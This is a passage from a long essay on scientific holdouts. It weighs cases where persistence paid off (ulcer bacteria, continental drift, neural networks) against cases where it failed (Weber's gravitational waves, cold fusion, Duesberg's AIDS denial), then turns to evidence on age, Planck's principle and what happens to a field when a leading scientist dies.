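When Warren and Marshall published their findings in 1983 and 1984, many colleagues were sceptical. Marshall drank a solution containing the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers then replicated the findings, which persuaded the field, and in 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. Marshall blamed part of the delay on the financial interests of drug companies. But ten years is not very long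 for other laboratories to confirm a discovery and for doctors to test a treatment based on it, so most of the lost time came before Warren and Marshall published.

### Whether the bacterial theory was still alive in 1954

Palmer can only have ended research on the bacterial theory if people were still doing it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested whether they were in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word that includes it. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail.

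They also searched the medical database PubMed more widely, for the years before and after Palmer's study. Their search terms included vagotomy, an operation that reduces stomach acid by cutting the vagus nerve.

| Papers on peptic ulcers | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioning bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Mentioning acid | 71 | 136 |
| Mentioning vagotomy | 234 | 205 |
| All | 2,579 | 3,251 |

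Papers that mention bacteria make up 0.4 per cent of the total in both periods. If Palmer had stopped a thriving line of research, this share should have fallen. Most of the ten earlier papers were not about the bacterial theory, and some dealt with infections that set in after an ulcer had perforated.

The searches have gaps. Radomski and colleagues could not obtain 21 of the 184 papers they found on causes, and researchers who published in other languages may have taken bacteria more seriously. The searches begin in 1943, so they also cannot show when the theory lost support. But a flourishing English-language programme would surely have left more evidence than the searches found.

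Early supporters of the bacterial theory of ulcers had blamed the wrong microbes. Around 1907 a researcher named Turck linked ulcers to *Bacillus coli*, and in 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought spread from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses. Others failed to replicate either finding. Rosenow's remedy, surgically removing the infected parts, proved dangerous and impractical. From the 1940s surgeons had success with cutting the vagus nerve (vagotomy), and a sharp rise in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War convinced many doctors that stress caused the disease.

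These failures complicate the argument for stubbornness. The bacterial theory was a family of theories, most of them wrong, rather than a single option as in a bandit model. A stubborn follower of Rosenow would have kept testing streptococci from the mouth. Her honest reports of failure might have made every bacterial explanation look worse, including the correct one.

Persistence would have been more useful after 1940, when Freedberg and Barron had the right kind of bacteria and the right stain. Their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. By 1954, the theory had few supporters left to persist with it, at least among those publishing in English.

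Radomski and colleagues add that when a flawed study circulates widely, more people can notice its flaws. They doubt that historians will easily find another case in which a misleading result spread so fast that it ended work on a good theory. They count continental drift among the few good theories that scientists abandoned or ignored too early, but its rejection had other causes.

### Continental drift

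In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He cited similar rocks and fossils on different continents and evidence of past climates. Many geologists rejected the idea, and Americans were especially hostile.

Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the usual explanation for American opposition to the theory, which is that nobody knew what could make continents move. The Irish geologist John Joly suggested that heat from radioactive elements periodically melted the layer beneath the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes thought that this heat would drive slow currents in the Earth's mantle that carried the continents along. Many geologists believed that Holmes had found the cause, but American opposition continued.

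Oreskes attributes this opposition to three earlier commitments. American geologists thought that good scientists weighed several hypotheses against the evidence, whereas Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. Drift also appeared to contradict a model they had used with great success, in which mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. And they relied on the present to interpret the past, for instance when inferring ancient climates from fossils, and moving continents made such inferences less secure.

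In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, explained the matching fossils differently, proposing that land bridges had once connected the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was popular in the United States.

Much of the stubbornness in this case therefore came from the majority. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) describes American earth scientists as united in their opposition, although the Harvard professor Reginald Daly was a notable exception. These opponents were like the seven simulated scientists who all learned as students that theory A was hopeless.

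*American Intransigence*, published online in 2007, disputes the claim, often made by historians, that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists turned Americans against Wegener. It notes that Americans had already discussed continental drift extensively, and it denies that the symposium papers gave good reason to reject every form of drift.

Solomon argues in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* that biases on both sides of the debate helped science by spreading researchers across the rival theories. She calls these influences "decision vectors", a neutral term for influences such as pride, peer pressure and a preference for one's own data. Geologists who had worked in the Southern Hemisphere were more likely to accept continental drift. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* similarly says that few North American geologists had research interests there and that drift answered questions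 they were not asking.

Solomon's main example is Holmes, who had worked in the Southern Hemisphere and was drawn to drift partly because it offered a way for radioactive heat to escape from the Earth. In 1944 he argued for drift in a textbook that became the standard one in English outside the United States. Solomon believes the book gave young British geologists a bias towards drift, and that this bias helped bring about plate tectonics, the modern theory of how the Earth's surface moves.

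Oreskes's history supports this only in part. In the 1950s two British groups measured the magnetism of old rocks to understand the Earth's magnetic field, and found that the rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Geophysicists were at first more inclined to think that the poles had wandered, which would be surprising if they had a strong bias towards continental drift. They turned to drift only in the late 1950s, after comparing results from India and Australia.

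The decisive evidence came from the sea floor, which the US Office of Naval Research had paid scientists to study for military purposes. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges while the Earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses, the rock should record the reversals as parallel stripes. Scientists had confirmed this pattern by 1966.

The holdouts did little of the testing that settled the question. Unlike in a bandit problem, much of the evidence came from people who were studying something else, some of whom opposed drift. Solomon mentions the marine geophysicist Maurice Ewing, who resisted the theory after his own results had at first seemed to count against it.

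Holmes kept mantle currents available as an explanation for continental drift, and the American geologist Harry Hess revived the idea when he looked for a cause of drift around 1960. Holmes and Daly could defend drift while holding ordinary academic posts, and neither needed a research programme devoted to it.

Solomon argues that biases do not always balance out. In genetics, she says, they strongly favoured the view that the nucleus controls the rest of the cell, and geneticists took many years to accept important results by Barbara McClintock and Ruth Sager. "There is no invisible hand of reason", she writes, so institutions may have to support neglected approaches with grants and prizes.

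Solomon regards the agreement on plate tectonics as a good one because the theory had all the empirical successes. Oreskes replies in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met this standard. She also criticizes Solomon for praising dissent without considering how people have used it as a political weapon, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

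### Neural networks after the perceptron

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early network, the perceptron, with money from the Office of Naval Research. The main rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

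In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections had serious limitations. They offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with several layers, but many people took the book to show that the whole approach was hopeless.

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that much of the field had moved on to other work before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group was applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to robotics after the funding for their network ran out in 1966.

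Like Palmer's study, *Perceptrons* became famous for ending research that many or most people had already given up. The parallel is inexact because Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s and had helped drive people away. Papert later wrote, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history cast him in a romantic story that resembled a fairy tale.

Rosenblatt stayed in the field, and in his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak. The Office of Naval Research usually had about $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions but preferred symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

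Two former officials at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that more money might not have helped. Marshall Yovits thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless because the hardware for it did not exist. Marvin Denicoff said that most programmes make 80 or 90 per cent of their progress within a few years, and that he had often heard researchers claim they needed only one more year. Both men had some reason to defend their agency's decisions, but Denicoff's complaint describes a real difficulty, because funders may be unable to tell which holdouts are right when they have to decide.

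A small number of researchers continued working on neural networks in the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work belonged to neuroscience and psychology rather than AI, where symbolic methods dominated. Researchers used networks to model how the brain stores memories, for example. Such models had an audience outside AI and could be useful even if they never led to an intelligent machine.

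These researchers knew little about one another's work. In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organized a small meeting in California because, as Anderson told Olazaran, people were doing similar things without communicating. Similar meetings followed about once a year from 1981 to 1984. The participants had developed their ideas separately and then combined them, much like the groups in Derex and Boyd's medicine game. But their isolation was unplanned and may also have slowed them down.

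They were soon working with converts from symbolic AI, David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who had found it poorly suited to common-sense reasoning and other flexible kinds of thought. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method called back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how each connection should change, even when the network has several layers. Rosenblatt's generation had failed to find such a method.

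Paul Werbos had developed a similar algorithm in the 1970s, which was an important part of the answer. But he met resistance to using it for neural networks and, like Lykoudis, could not get colleagues to take it up.

Researchers in 1986 also had far better computers. Terrence Sejnowski, a member of Rumelhart's group, estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. At that rate, the same money bought about 2,500 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1969. Olazaran, a sociologist, agrees that better computers helped the revival but says they do not explain the new ideas. He denies that scientific disputes end because one side is technically superior, so he emphasizes alliances and funding. His interviews and dates are useful even to readers who reject that view.

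He finished his study in 1991, when the outcome was still uncertain. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest. They had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using graphics processors. Neither was available in 1986, so even with a correct theory and a good learning method, researchers had to wait for the data and computing power.

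### How much time stubbornness could have saved

Before scientists have the means to test a theory properly, a holdout can preserve it but has little chance of proving it. More stubbornness could therefore have saved time mainly in the period after those means became available. A rough estimate of that period is possible for each case:

| Theory | Means of testing it | Available from | Important result | Time between |
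| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacteria cause ulcers | Silver staining of stomach tissue | 1940 or earlier | 1979 | About 40 years |
| Continents drift | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor | 1950s | 1966 | Up to 16 years |
| Neural networks can learn difficult tasks | A way to train several layers | 1970s | 1986 | Up to 16 years |

The figure for ulcers is probably too high, because a silver stain can show that bacteria are present but not that they cause the disease. Doctors also needed to find out whether killing the bacteria cured ulcers, and the first report of treating ulcers with an antibiotic dates from 1951. Counting from then still gives nearly 30 years. Persistence could have saved more time here than in the other cases, but the bacterial theory had very few persistent supporters.

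For neural networks, the estimate leaves out the price of computing, which would have limited anyone who tried to train large networks in the 1970s. But the resistance Werbos met suggests that some of the delay was avoidable. It might have been shorter if he had been more stubborn or if colleagues had been willing to try his method.

How much sooner geologists could have accepted continental drift depends on how much evidence they needed. If they had to wait for the sea-floor surveys, even very determined supporters could have gained only a few years. Oreskes argues that lack of evidence was never the problem, and points out that plate tectonics has largely confirmed what Wegener and his South African supporter Alexander du Toit presented before 1940. If she is right, geologists could have accepted drift decades earlier, but only if its opponents had been less stubborn, since its supporters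 were already stubborn enough.

Few of the holdouts depended on money meant for their unpopular theory. Lykoudis had his medical practice, Holmes and Daly had academic posts, and many neural-network researchers had work in neuroscience or psychology. Rosenblatt depended on such money more, because although he had other projects, he wanted to build large perceptrons and no agency would pay for them. A colleague at Cornell recalled that Rosenblatt had very little research money left in the last months of his life.

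## Historical holdouts who were proved wrong

When Rosenblatt died in 1971, nobody could be sure that large neural networks would ever work. While a question is still open, a holdout who is right can look much like one who is wrong. The physicist Joseph Weber wrongly insisted for 30 years that he had detected gravitational waves, and the biologist Peter Duesberg wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Nobody has reliably done it since, but a small group of researchers still hopes to.

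### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that colliding black holes and other violent events send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. For decades physicists assumed nobody could detect them. Weber, who worked at the University of Maryland, hung heavy aluminium bars in vacuum chambers and attached crystals that turned their vibrations into electrical signals. Heat, traffic and earth tremors also make a bar vibrate, so he looked for moments when two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart both vibrated strongly. He then shifted one bar's record in time and counted again to estimate how often this would happen by chance.

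In 1969 Joseph Weber announced more coincident signals between his detectors than chance could explain. They implied about a thousand times as many gravitational waves as physicists expected from Einstein's theory, but several groups took him seriously enough to build their own detectors. Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had seen nothing in 18 days of serious data collection, nor had Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs in three months.

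Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, counts six experiments that failed to find the gravity waves Weber had reported, and explains why physicists trusted them over Weber's. The groups exchanged data and computer programs and checked one another's results. They tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and found nothing. When they sent pulses of known energy into their bars, their own methods could detect the pulses, but Weber's could not. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences, and he once reported coincidences between records made four hours apart. By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected his claim.

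Critics also suspected him of adjusting his threshold, the strength a vibration needed to count as a signal, until he got a result. Franklin and Collins (2016), in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, quote a physicist who said that Weber defined signals in twelve ways and tried twenty thresholds for each. The physicist was repeating a common opinion, not describing something he had seen. But a short calculation shows why it would matter. Chance produces an excess of three standard deviations in about one analysis in 740. Among 240 independent analyses, the probability of at least one such excess is

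1 − (1 − 1/740)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.28

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real probability would be lower, though probably still well above 1 in 740.

Weber replied in 1976 with evidence that his excess did not depend on the threshold. It was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold and more than 3 over a wide range of higher ones. No physicist published an answer. Franklin suggests that checking the claim may have required somebody else to reanalyse Weber's data, and he concludes that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Physicists had stopped listening to him, like the doctors in Holman and Bruner's model.

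Weber kept looking for reasons his bars might be more sensitive than other physicists believed. He had suggested in 1970 that a passing wave might release energy stored in the bar. Ronald Drever's group tested this by sending in pulses too weak to detect, and in two months none became detectable. In 1984 Weber extended a related theory to neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. He calculated that a stiff crystal scatters neutrinos in proportion to the square of its number of atoms, rather than to the number itself. If he was right, a sapphire small enough to hold in one hand could replace a detector containing 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. He also reported measuring the resulting force.

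Although Weber had been discredited, physicists still examined his new claim on its merits. Several theorists found mistakes in the calculation or pointed to existing experiments that contradicted it. In 1992 Franson and Jacobs hung up sapphire discs and looked for a push from the sun's neutrinos at sunrise. A single run should have revealed a force of the size Weber had reported, but they saw no sign of one. They had run the test because they thought important experiments should be repeated even when nobody understands the results.

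### How physicists decided against Weber

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the physicists during the dispute. He argued that the failed replications alone did not oblige anyone to reject Weber's results. Physicists needed a working detector to find out whether gravitational waves were arriving, but they could only tell whether a detector worked by checking that it picked up waves when they arrived. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Builders of a powerful laser avoid this problem because anyone can see whether the laser vaporizes concrete, but physicists had no equally obvious test for Weber's bars. In Collins's view, the critics' detectors might have been the faulty ones, and Garwin used forceful rhetoric to persuade people to blame Weber's instead.

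Franklin worked mainly from published papers and thinks the accumulated negative results settled the matter rationally. He and Collins disagree most clearly about the test pulses. Franklin considers a method that misses pulses of known energy a poor one. Collins replies on his website that Weber could have rejected the test, because an electrical pulse may not affect a bar the way a gravitational wave does. He adds that he never called the critics irrational or said replication was impossible. By 2016 they agreed that social influences play some part in how scientists come to accept results, but they still disagreed about method and about what some of the physicists had intended.

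Collins's argument shows that a determined holdout can always find a reason to dismiss a failed replication, though it doesn't make Weber's results more credible. The bandit models leave out such disputes. In Zollman's model, everybody agrees on which trials succeeded, so the scientists never have to argue about whether the equipment was working.

### Weber's part in the eventual discovery

*The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) lists twelve groups that built detectors because of Weber's work. Tyson and Giffard rejected his findings in a 1978 review, but wrote that this research would not be happening without his pioneering experiments. They also argued that the failure to confirm his results showed the need for more sensitive detectors. Tyson told Lindley, in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, that refuting Weber only made other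 researchers try harder.

In September 2015 physicists finally detected gravitational waves, from two merging black holes. They used LIGO, a pair of observatories where lasers measure tiny movements of widely separated mirrors. Robert Forward, who had once worked in Weber's group, had built a small instrument of this general kind by about 1970. According to *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021), all the projects based on bars had stopped taking data by 2016, and the far more sensitive laser instruments never detected events as large as those Weber had claimed.

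The physicist Freeman Dyson argued with Weber for years about what his signals meant. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Unfashionable Pursuits, Leaps in the Dark, and Detecting Gravitational Waves*, Dyson wrote that Weber's example shows how "even a failed venture can point the way to ultimate success". That is true of Weber's decision to build detectors, and perhaps even of his mistaken announcement, which was exciting and testable. But Weber did both before the physics community turned against him. If he had withdrawn the claim in 1975, other groups would probably still have had the same reasons to build better instruments.

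Weber's later persistence cost other people fairly little money. The US National Science Foundation had cut his support to 50,000 dollars a year by 1975, and in some later years gave him nothing. The damage to his own reputation was a far greater loss. He kept two bar detectors running until he died in 2000.

### Cold fusion and the sceptics who tried again

In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two electrochemists at the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion powers the sun and normally requires enormous heat. Pons and Fleischmann had used an electric current to load palladium with a heavy form of hydrogen, and they reported more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Other laboratories could not readily reproduce the result. Ball writes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the claim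 was discredited within months.

A few researchers kept working on cold fusion. In the 1990s Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, reported extra heat only when the palladium contained more than a certain amount of hydrogen. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* explains that the metal is unstable in this state, so reliable measurement is hard. This leads to the experimenter's regress again, because believers can say that the failed experiments never reached the right conditions, and sceptics can answer that an effect which appears only when measurement is difficult is probably an error.

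Mainstream academic researchers left the subject alone for about 30 years, so believers produced most of the new data. Their results could have been misleading even if everybody was honest, because people who find nothing tend to leave such a field, while those who think they have seen something stay. A reader who looked only at the work of those who stayed would see a higher success rate than the rate across all attempts.

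Google then paid sceptical scientists to re-examine cold fusion, spending about 10 million dollars according to *Google funds cold fusion research*. The University of British Columbia's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that the group included about 30 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists. They began by checking earlier claims and put their own work through strict internal review. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), they reported finding no evidence of the effect.

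These scientists pursued a theory they did not accept, but they kept working on it for several years rather than giving up after the first failure, as doubters might. They wrote that scepticism was still justified, but that ruling out cold fusion completely would require more work on the conditions in which believers expect it. They also had another reason to do the work well, since they expected to learn something about how metals absorb hydrogen. By 2019 they had published nine peer-reviewed papers, and Ball thinks their later work has borne out this expectation.

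Such a project can be worth funding even at low odds. If cold fusion had one chance in 10,000 of being real, 10 million dollars would be a fair price for a discovery worth 100 billion. But the same reasoning would justify a second attempt after the first failed, and perhaps a third. A funder has to lower the odds after each failure, but nobody knows by how much when the experimenters may never have created the right conditions.

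### Duesberg and AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV is harmless. One of his main arguments was that HIV had not met Koch's postulates, a traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease. To meet them, researchers have to find the microbe in people who have the disease, isolate it, and show that it causes the disease in a new host.

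According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, animal experiments and the accidental infection of laboratory workers and dental patients appeared to meet this demand. Drugs that target HIV provided further evidence. A randomized trial found that one of them, zidovudine, made mothers less likely to infect their babies, and combinations of such drugs proved very effective in patients. Researchers expected the denial to fade, but it had a minor revival in the early 2000s, and Duesberg did not concede.

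Duesberg also produced far less evidence than a holdout in a bandit model does. *Commentary: Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* points out that neither he nor the other well-known deniers it discusses had ever worked with HIV or AIDS. They mostly disputed other people's results.

Their views reached the South African government indirectly. *Emergence of universal antiretroviral therapy coverage in South Africa* traces the policy back to the mid-1990s, when the health minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, already opposed giving HIV drugs to pregnant women. In 1997 Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, promoted a supposed AIDS treatment called virodene. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* describes how Mbeki later received a newspaper article by a magistrate who had no medical training and had drawn on American deniers' arguments.

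As president, Mbeki said in 1999 that zidovudine was toxic and that the government would not supply it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and appointed Duesberg and another denier, David Rasnick, to an advisory panel. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The government restricted the use of nevirapine, which it could have had for free, and obstructed grants from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment.

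Duesberg therefore did not start this policy, and it might have gone ahead without him. But he was an established scientist who agreed with the president, and this made it easier to present a settled question as an open one.

### Estimating the lives lost

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment that people received between 2000 and 2005 with what the government could reasonably have provided. They used the number of AIDS deaths each year as the number of people who had needed treatment, and calculated

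lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

| Year | AIDS deaths | Feasible coverage | Actual coverage used | Lives lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 270,000 | 5% | 3% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 10% | 3% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 20% | 3% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 30% | 3% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 40% | 10% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 50% | 23% | 86,400 |

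The total is 334,300 lives lost. Treatment would have given these people an average of 6.7 more years each, so the loss comes to about 2.2 million years of life. A "life lost" here means a person who died without those extra years, not one who would otherwise have reached old age.

Chigwedere and colleagues made a similar calculation for babies. They assumed that mothers passed HIV to 60,000 babies a year and that a single dose of nevirapine for mother and child would have prevented 47 per cent of those infections. In 2004 the programme could have reached 45 per cent of infected mothers but reached only 10 per cent, which gives 60,000 × 0.35 × 0.47, or about 9,900 avoidable infections. Over the six years there were about 35,500 such infections, which meant the loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

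The estimate of lives lost depends most on the share of patients South Africa could feasibly have treated, which is a matter of judgement. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed it could have treated half of those in need by 2005, when neighbouring Botswana and Namibia were treating 85 and 71 per cent. Assuming 40 per cent instead lowers the estimate to 226,800, and assuming 70 per cent raises it to 503,300.

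The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with the Western Cape, the South African province that had defied national policy and provided the drugs. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports Nattrass's estimate that the government could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by matching the province's rate of treatment. The two totals cover different periods, so their closeness is partly a coincidence, but both methods put the loss in the hundreds of thousands.

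These are estimates of the effect of the government's decisions, and nobody knows what share of the deaths would still have happened if Duesberg had changed his mind. The models leave out this kind of harm. In the earlier deduction, holdouts matter only through the share of tests they waste, and by that measure a few deniers among thousands of AIDS researchers would hardly matter. They mattered because a government could choose which scientists to believe, and its citizens suffered the consequences.

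### What famous cases leave out

People far more often tell the story of a lone scientist who was right than of one who was wrong, and this can distort the record. Suppose there have been 1,000 holdouts and 20 of them were right. If historians remember half of those who were right and one in a hundred of those who were wrong, they will remember about ten of each. About half of the famous holdouts will then have been right, although only 2 per cent of all holdouts were.

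The failures that people remember are also unusual. Weber is famous because he founded a field, cold fusion because it promised unlimited energy, and Duesberg because of what happened in South Africa. A typical failed holdout probably spends her career on an idea that interests few people and does little harm to anyone else. Adding the three famous failures to the successful cases therefore doesn't show how often holdouts succeed or how much harm they do on average. Estimating either would require a list of holdouts drawn up before anyone knew how their theories would turn out.

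Historians may also disagree about what happened in a single case. In *Pluralism in Historiography*, Kinzel examines why studies of the same episode conflict and whether there are grounds for choosing between them. Collins and Franklin drew different lessons from Weber's case partly because Collins relied on interviews and Franklin on publications.

### Signs that were visible at the time

Case histories can still help test proposed warning signs. A sign is useless if holdouts who were right also showed it, or if those who were wrong did not.

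Both groups include scientists who made new predictions. Weber predicted a force from neutrinos that nobody else expected, and described his experiment well enough for others to test it. He also guarded against bias, for example by giving the data to a programmer who did not know what result to expect. His response to conflicting results counts against him. By 1988 his measured scattering was about a tenth of what his theory predicted, and he attributed the difference to neutrinos scattering more than once inside the crystal.

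Sharing data and methods helps others find mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Weber's critics shared more than he did, which was one reason to trust them. Werbos's method for training neural networks was available to anyone, but his colleagues would not take it up. Publication in a journal is no more reliable as a sign of who is right. Kalichman (2015), in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, notes that papers denying the cause of AIDS have occasionally passed peer review, and journals have then had to retract or correct them. Lykoudis, meanwhile, could not get his ulcer results published.

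A scientist could also say in advance what evidence would make her abandon her theory. Duesberg came close to doing this when he complained that HIV had not met Koch's postulates, but he kept his position after other researchers thought HIV had met them. Stating a condition is therefore useful mainly to colleagues and funders, who can hold the scientist to it.

The most informative sign was probably how a claim fared as other people's tests improved. Weber's signals should have become clearer in more sensitive detectors, but by 1975, within about six years of his announcement, they had disappeared. Cold fusion did not appear in careful new experiments, and the evidence that HIV causes AIDS grew stronger as treatment improved. By contrast, other laboratories found the ulcer bacterium once they looked for it properly, and neural networks improved with better training methods and faster computers.

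However, the sign appears only if other people run tests. In 1971 nobody could build the machine Rosenblatt wanted, so there was little to do about his theory but wait. Nobody else was testing Lykoudis's treatment in 1960, but his doubters could have given antibiotics to some of their own ulcer patients. They would have learned more from a small trial of this kind than from his persistence.

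## Publication records and the influence of established scientists

Lykoudis could not make his doubters run such a trial. Established scientists have far more influence over which theories their colleagues test. A few famous disputes are a poor guide to how they use that influence, but researchers can use publication records to compare hundreds of careers at once.

The physicist Max Planck made the best-known claim about established scientists. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows the idea, not because it convinces its opponents. People call this Planck's principle and often shorten it to "science advances one funeral at a time". In a less familiar version, Planck said that it rarely happens that "Saul becomes Paul".

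### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Taken literally, Planck's principle predicts very slow change, because nobody changes her mind and opinion shifts only as scientists are replaced. If careers last 40 years, a field replaces only a quarter of its members in ten years. Doctors went from widespread scepticism about the ulcer bacterium to an official recommendation of antibiotics in about ten years, so many of them must have changed their minds.

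A weaker version is that older scientists are merely slower to accept new theories. Nintil's *age and science* quotes several famous scientists who thought so. Darwin placed his hopes in "young and rising naturalists", and his ally Thomas Huxley suggested strangling men of science on their sixtieth birthday. Lavoisier was pleased that the young no longer believed in phlogiston.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the weaker version on Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, they studied the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted evolution. Other accounts of the study say that those who rejected the theory were about ten years older on average.

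These accounts are closer than they seem, because a ten-year gap in average age can go with a weak connection. Suppose that two camps are equally large, their average ages differ by ten years, and the ages within each camp have a standard deviation of 15 years. The share of the variation in age that lies between the camps is then

5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.10

A randomly chosen opponent of the theory is older than a randomly chosen supporter only about 68 per cent of the time.

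Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, found a similar result for economic historians. Older historians were less likely to accept cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, but year of birth explained less than 10 per cent of the variance. In geology, by contrast, older scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, possibly because supporting a controversial theory can damage a career and established scientists have less to fear.

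Age seems to matter somewhat more in everyday research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* uses the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 to measure how often scientists build on recent ideas. It finds that younger researchers do so more often, but that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author are the most likely to use new ideas. In biomedicine the last author usually runs the laboratory, so at least some senior scientists are supporting work on new ideas.

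The tests on Darwin's theory and plate tectonics share a weakness: both theories turned out to be right, so slowness to accept them looks like a failing. A scientist who is slow to accept every new theory would do badly in a study of evolution and very well in a study of cold fusion. To find out whether older scientists are too stubborn or just more cautious, researchers would also have to study theories that failed.

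### What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark about death in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by examining what happened to areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died early. They thought scientific revolutions would be a poor test because they are rare and scientists who resist them have too much to lose. They reasoned that established scientists might have more influence over ordinary research, where no new truth is obvious to everyone.

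The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61.

Azoulay and colleagues then defined the subfields these scientists had worked in. For each paper that a scientist had led in her last five years, an algorithm found similar papers in PubMed from their keywords, titles and abstracts. It does not use citations or collaborations, so it does not favour a scientist's friends. The resulting subfields are very narrow. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led 12 papers in his last five years and therefore had 12 subfields. For one of those papers, on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related papers.

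For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers in the same journal and year led by elite scientists who were still alive. They kept papers that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose leaders were within five years of the dead scientist's age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C led by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They compared 3,076 subfields of scientists who had died with 31,142 subfields of scientists who had not.

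The comparison is necessary because these subfields tend to shrink anyway. On average, activity peaked about two years before the death and then declined in both groups. Suppose scientists outside a leader's circle publish 100 papers a year in each of two subfields. Some years later, they publish 80 a year where the leader is alive and 87 where she has died. The estimated effect of the death is then an increase of about 9 per cent, the difference between 80 and 87.

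After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Neither figure includes the scientist's own papers. The co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so out of 100 papers, the subfield would lose about 2 and gain about 8. This agrees with the estimated rise of 5.2 per cent for all authors together, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over the following years.

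The additional papers were also unusually influential, judging by how often other scientists eventually cited them:

| Long-run citations, compared with all papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the dead scientist |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
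| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest increases were among the papers that other scientists cited most.

### Who had stayed away

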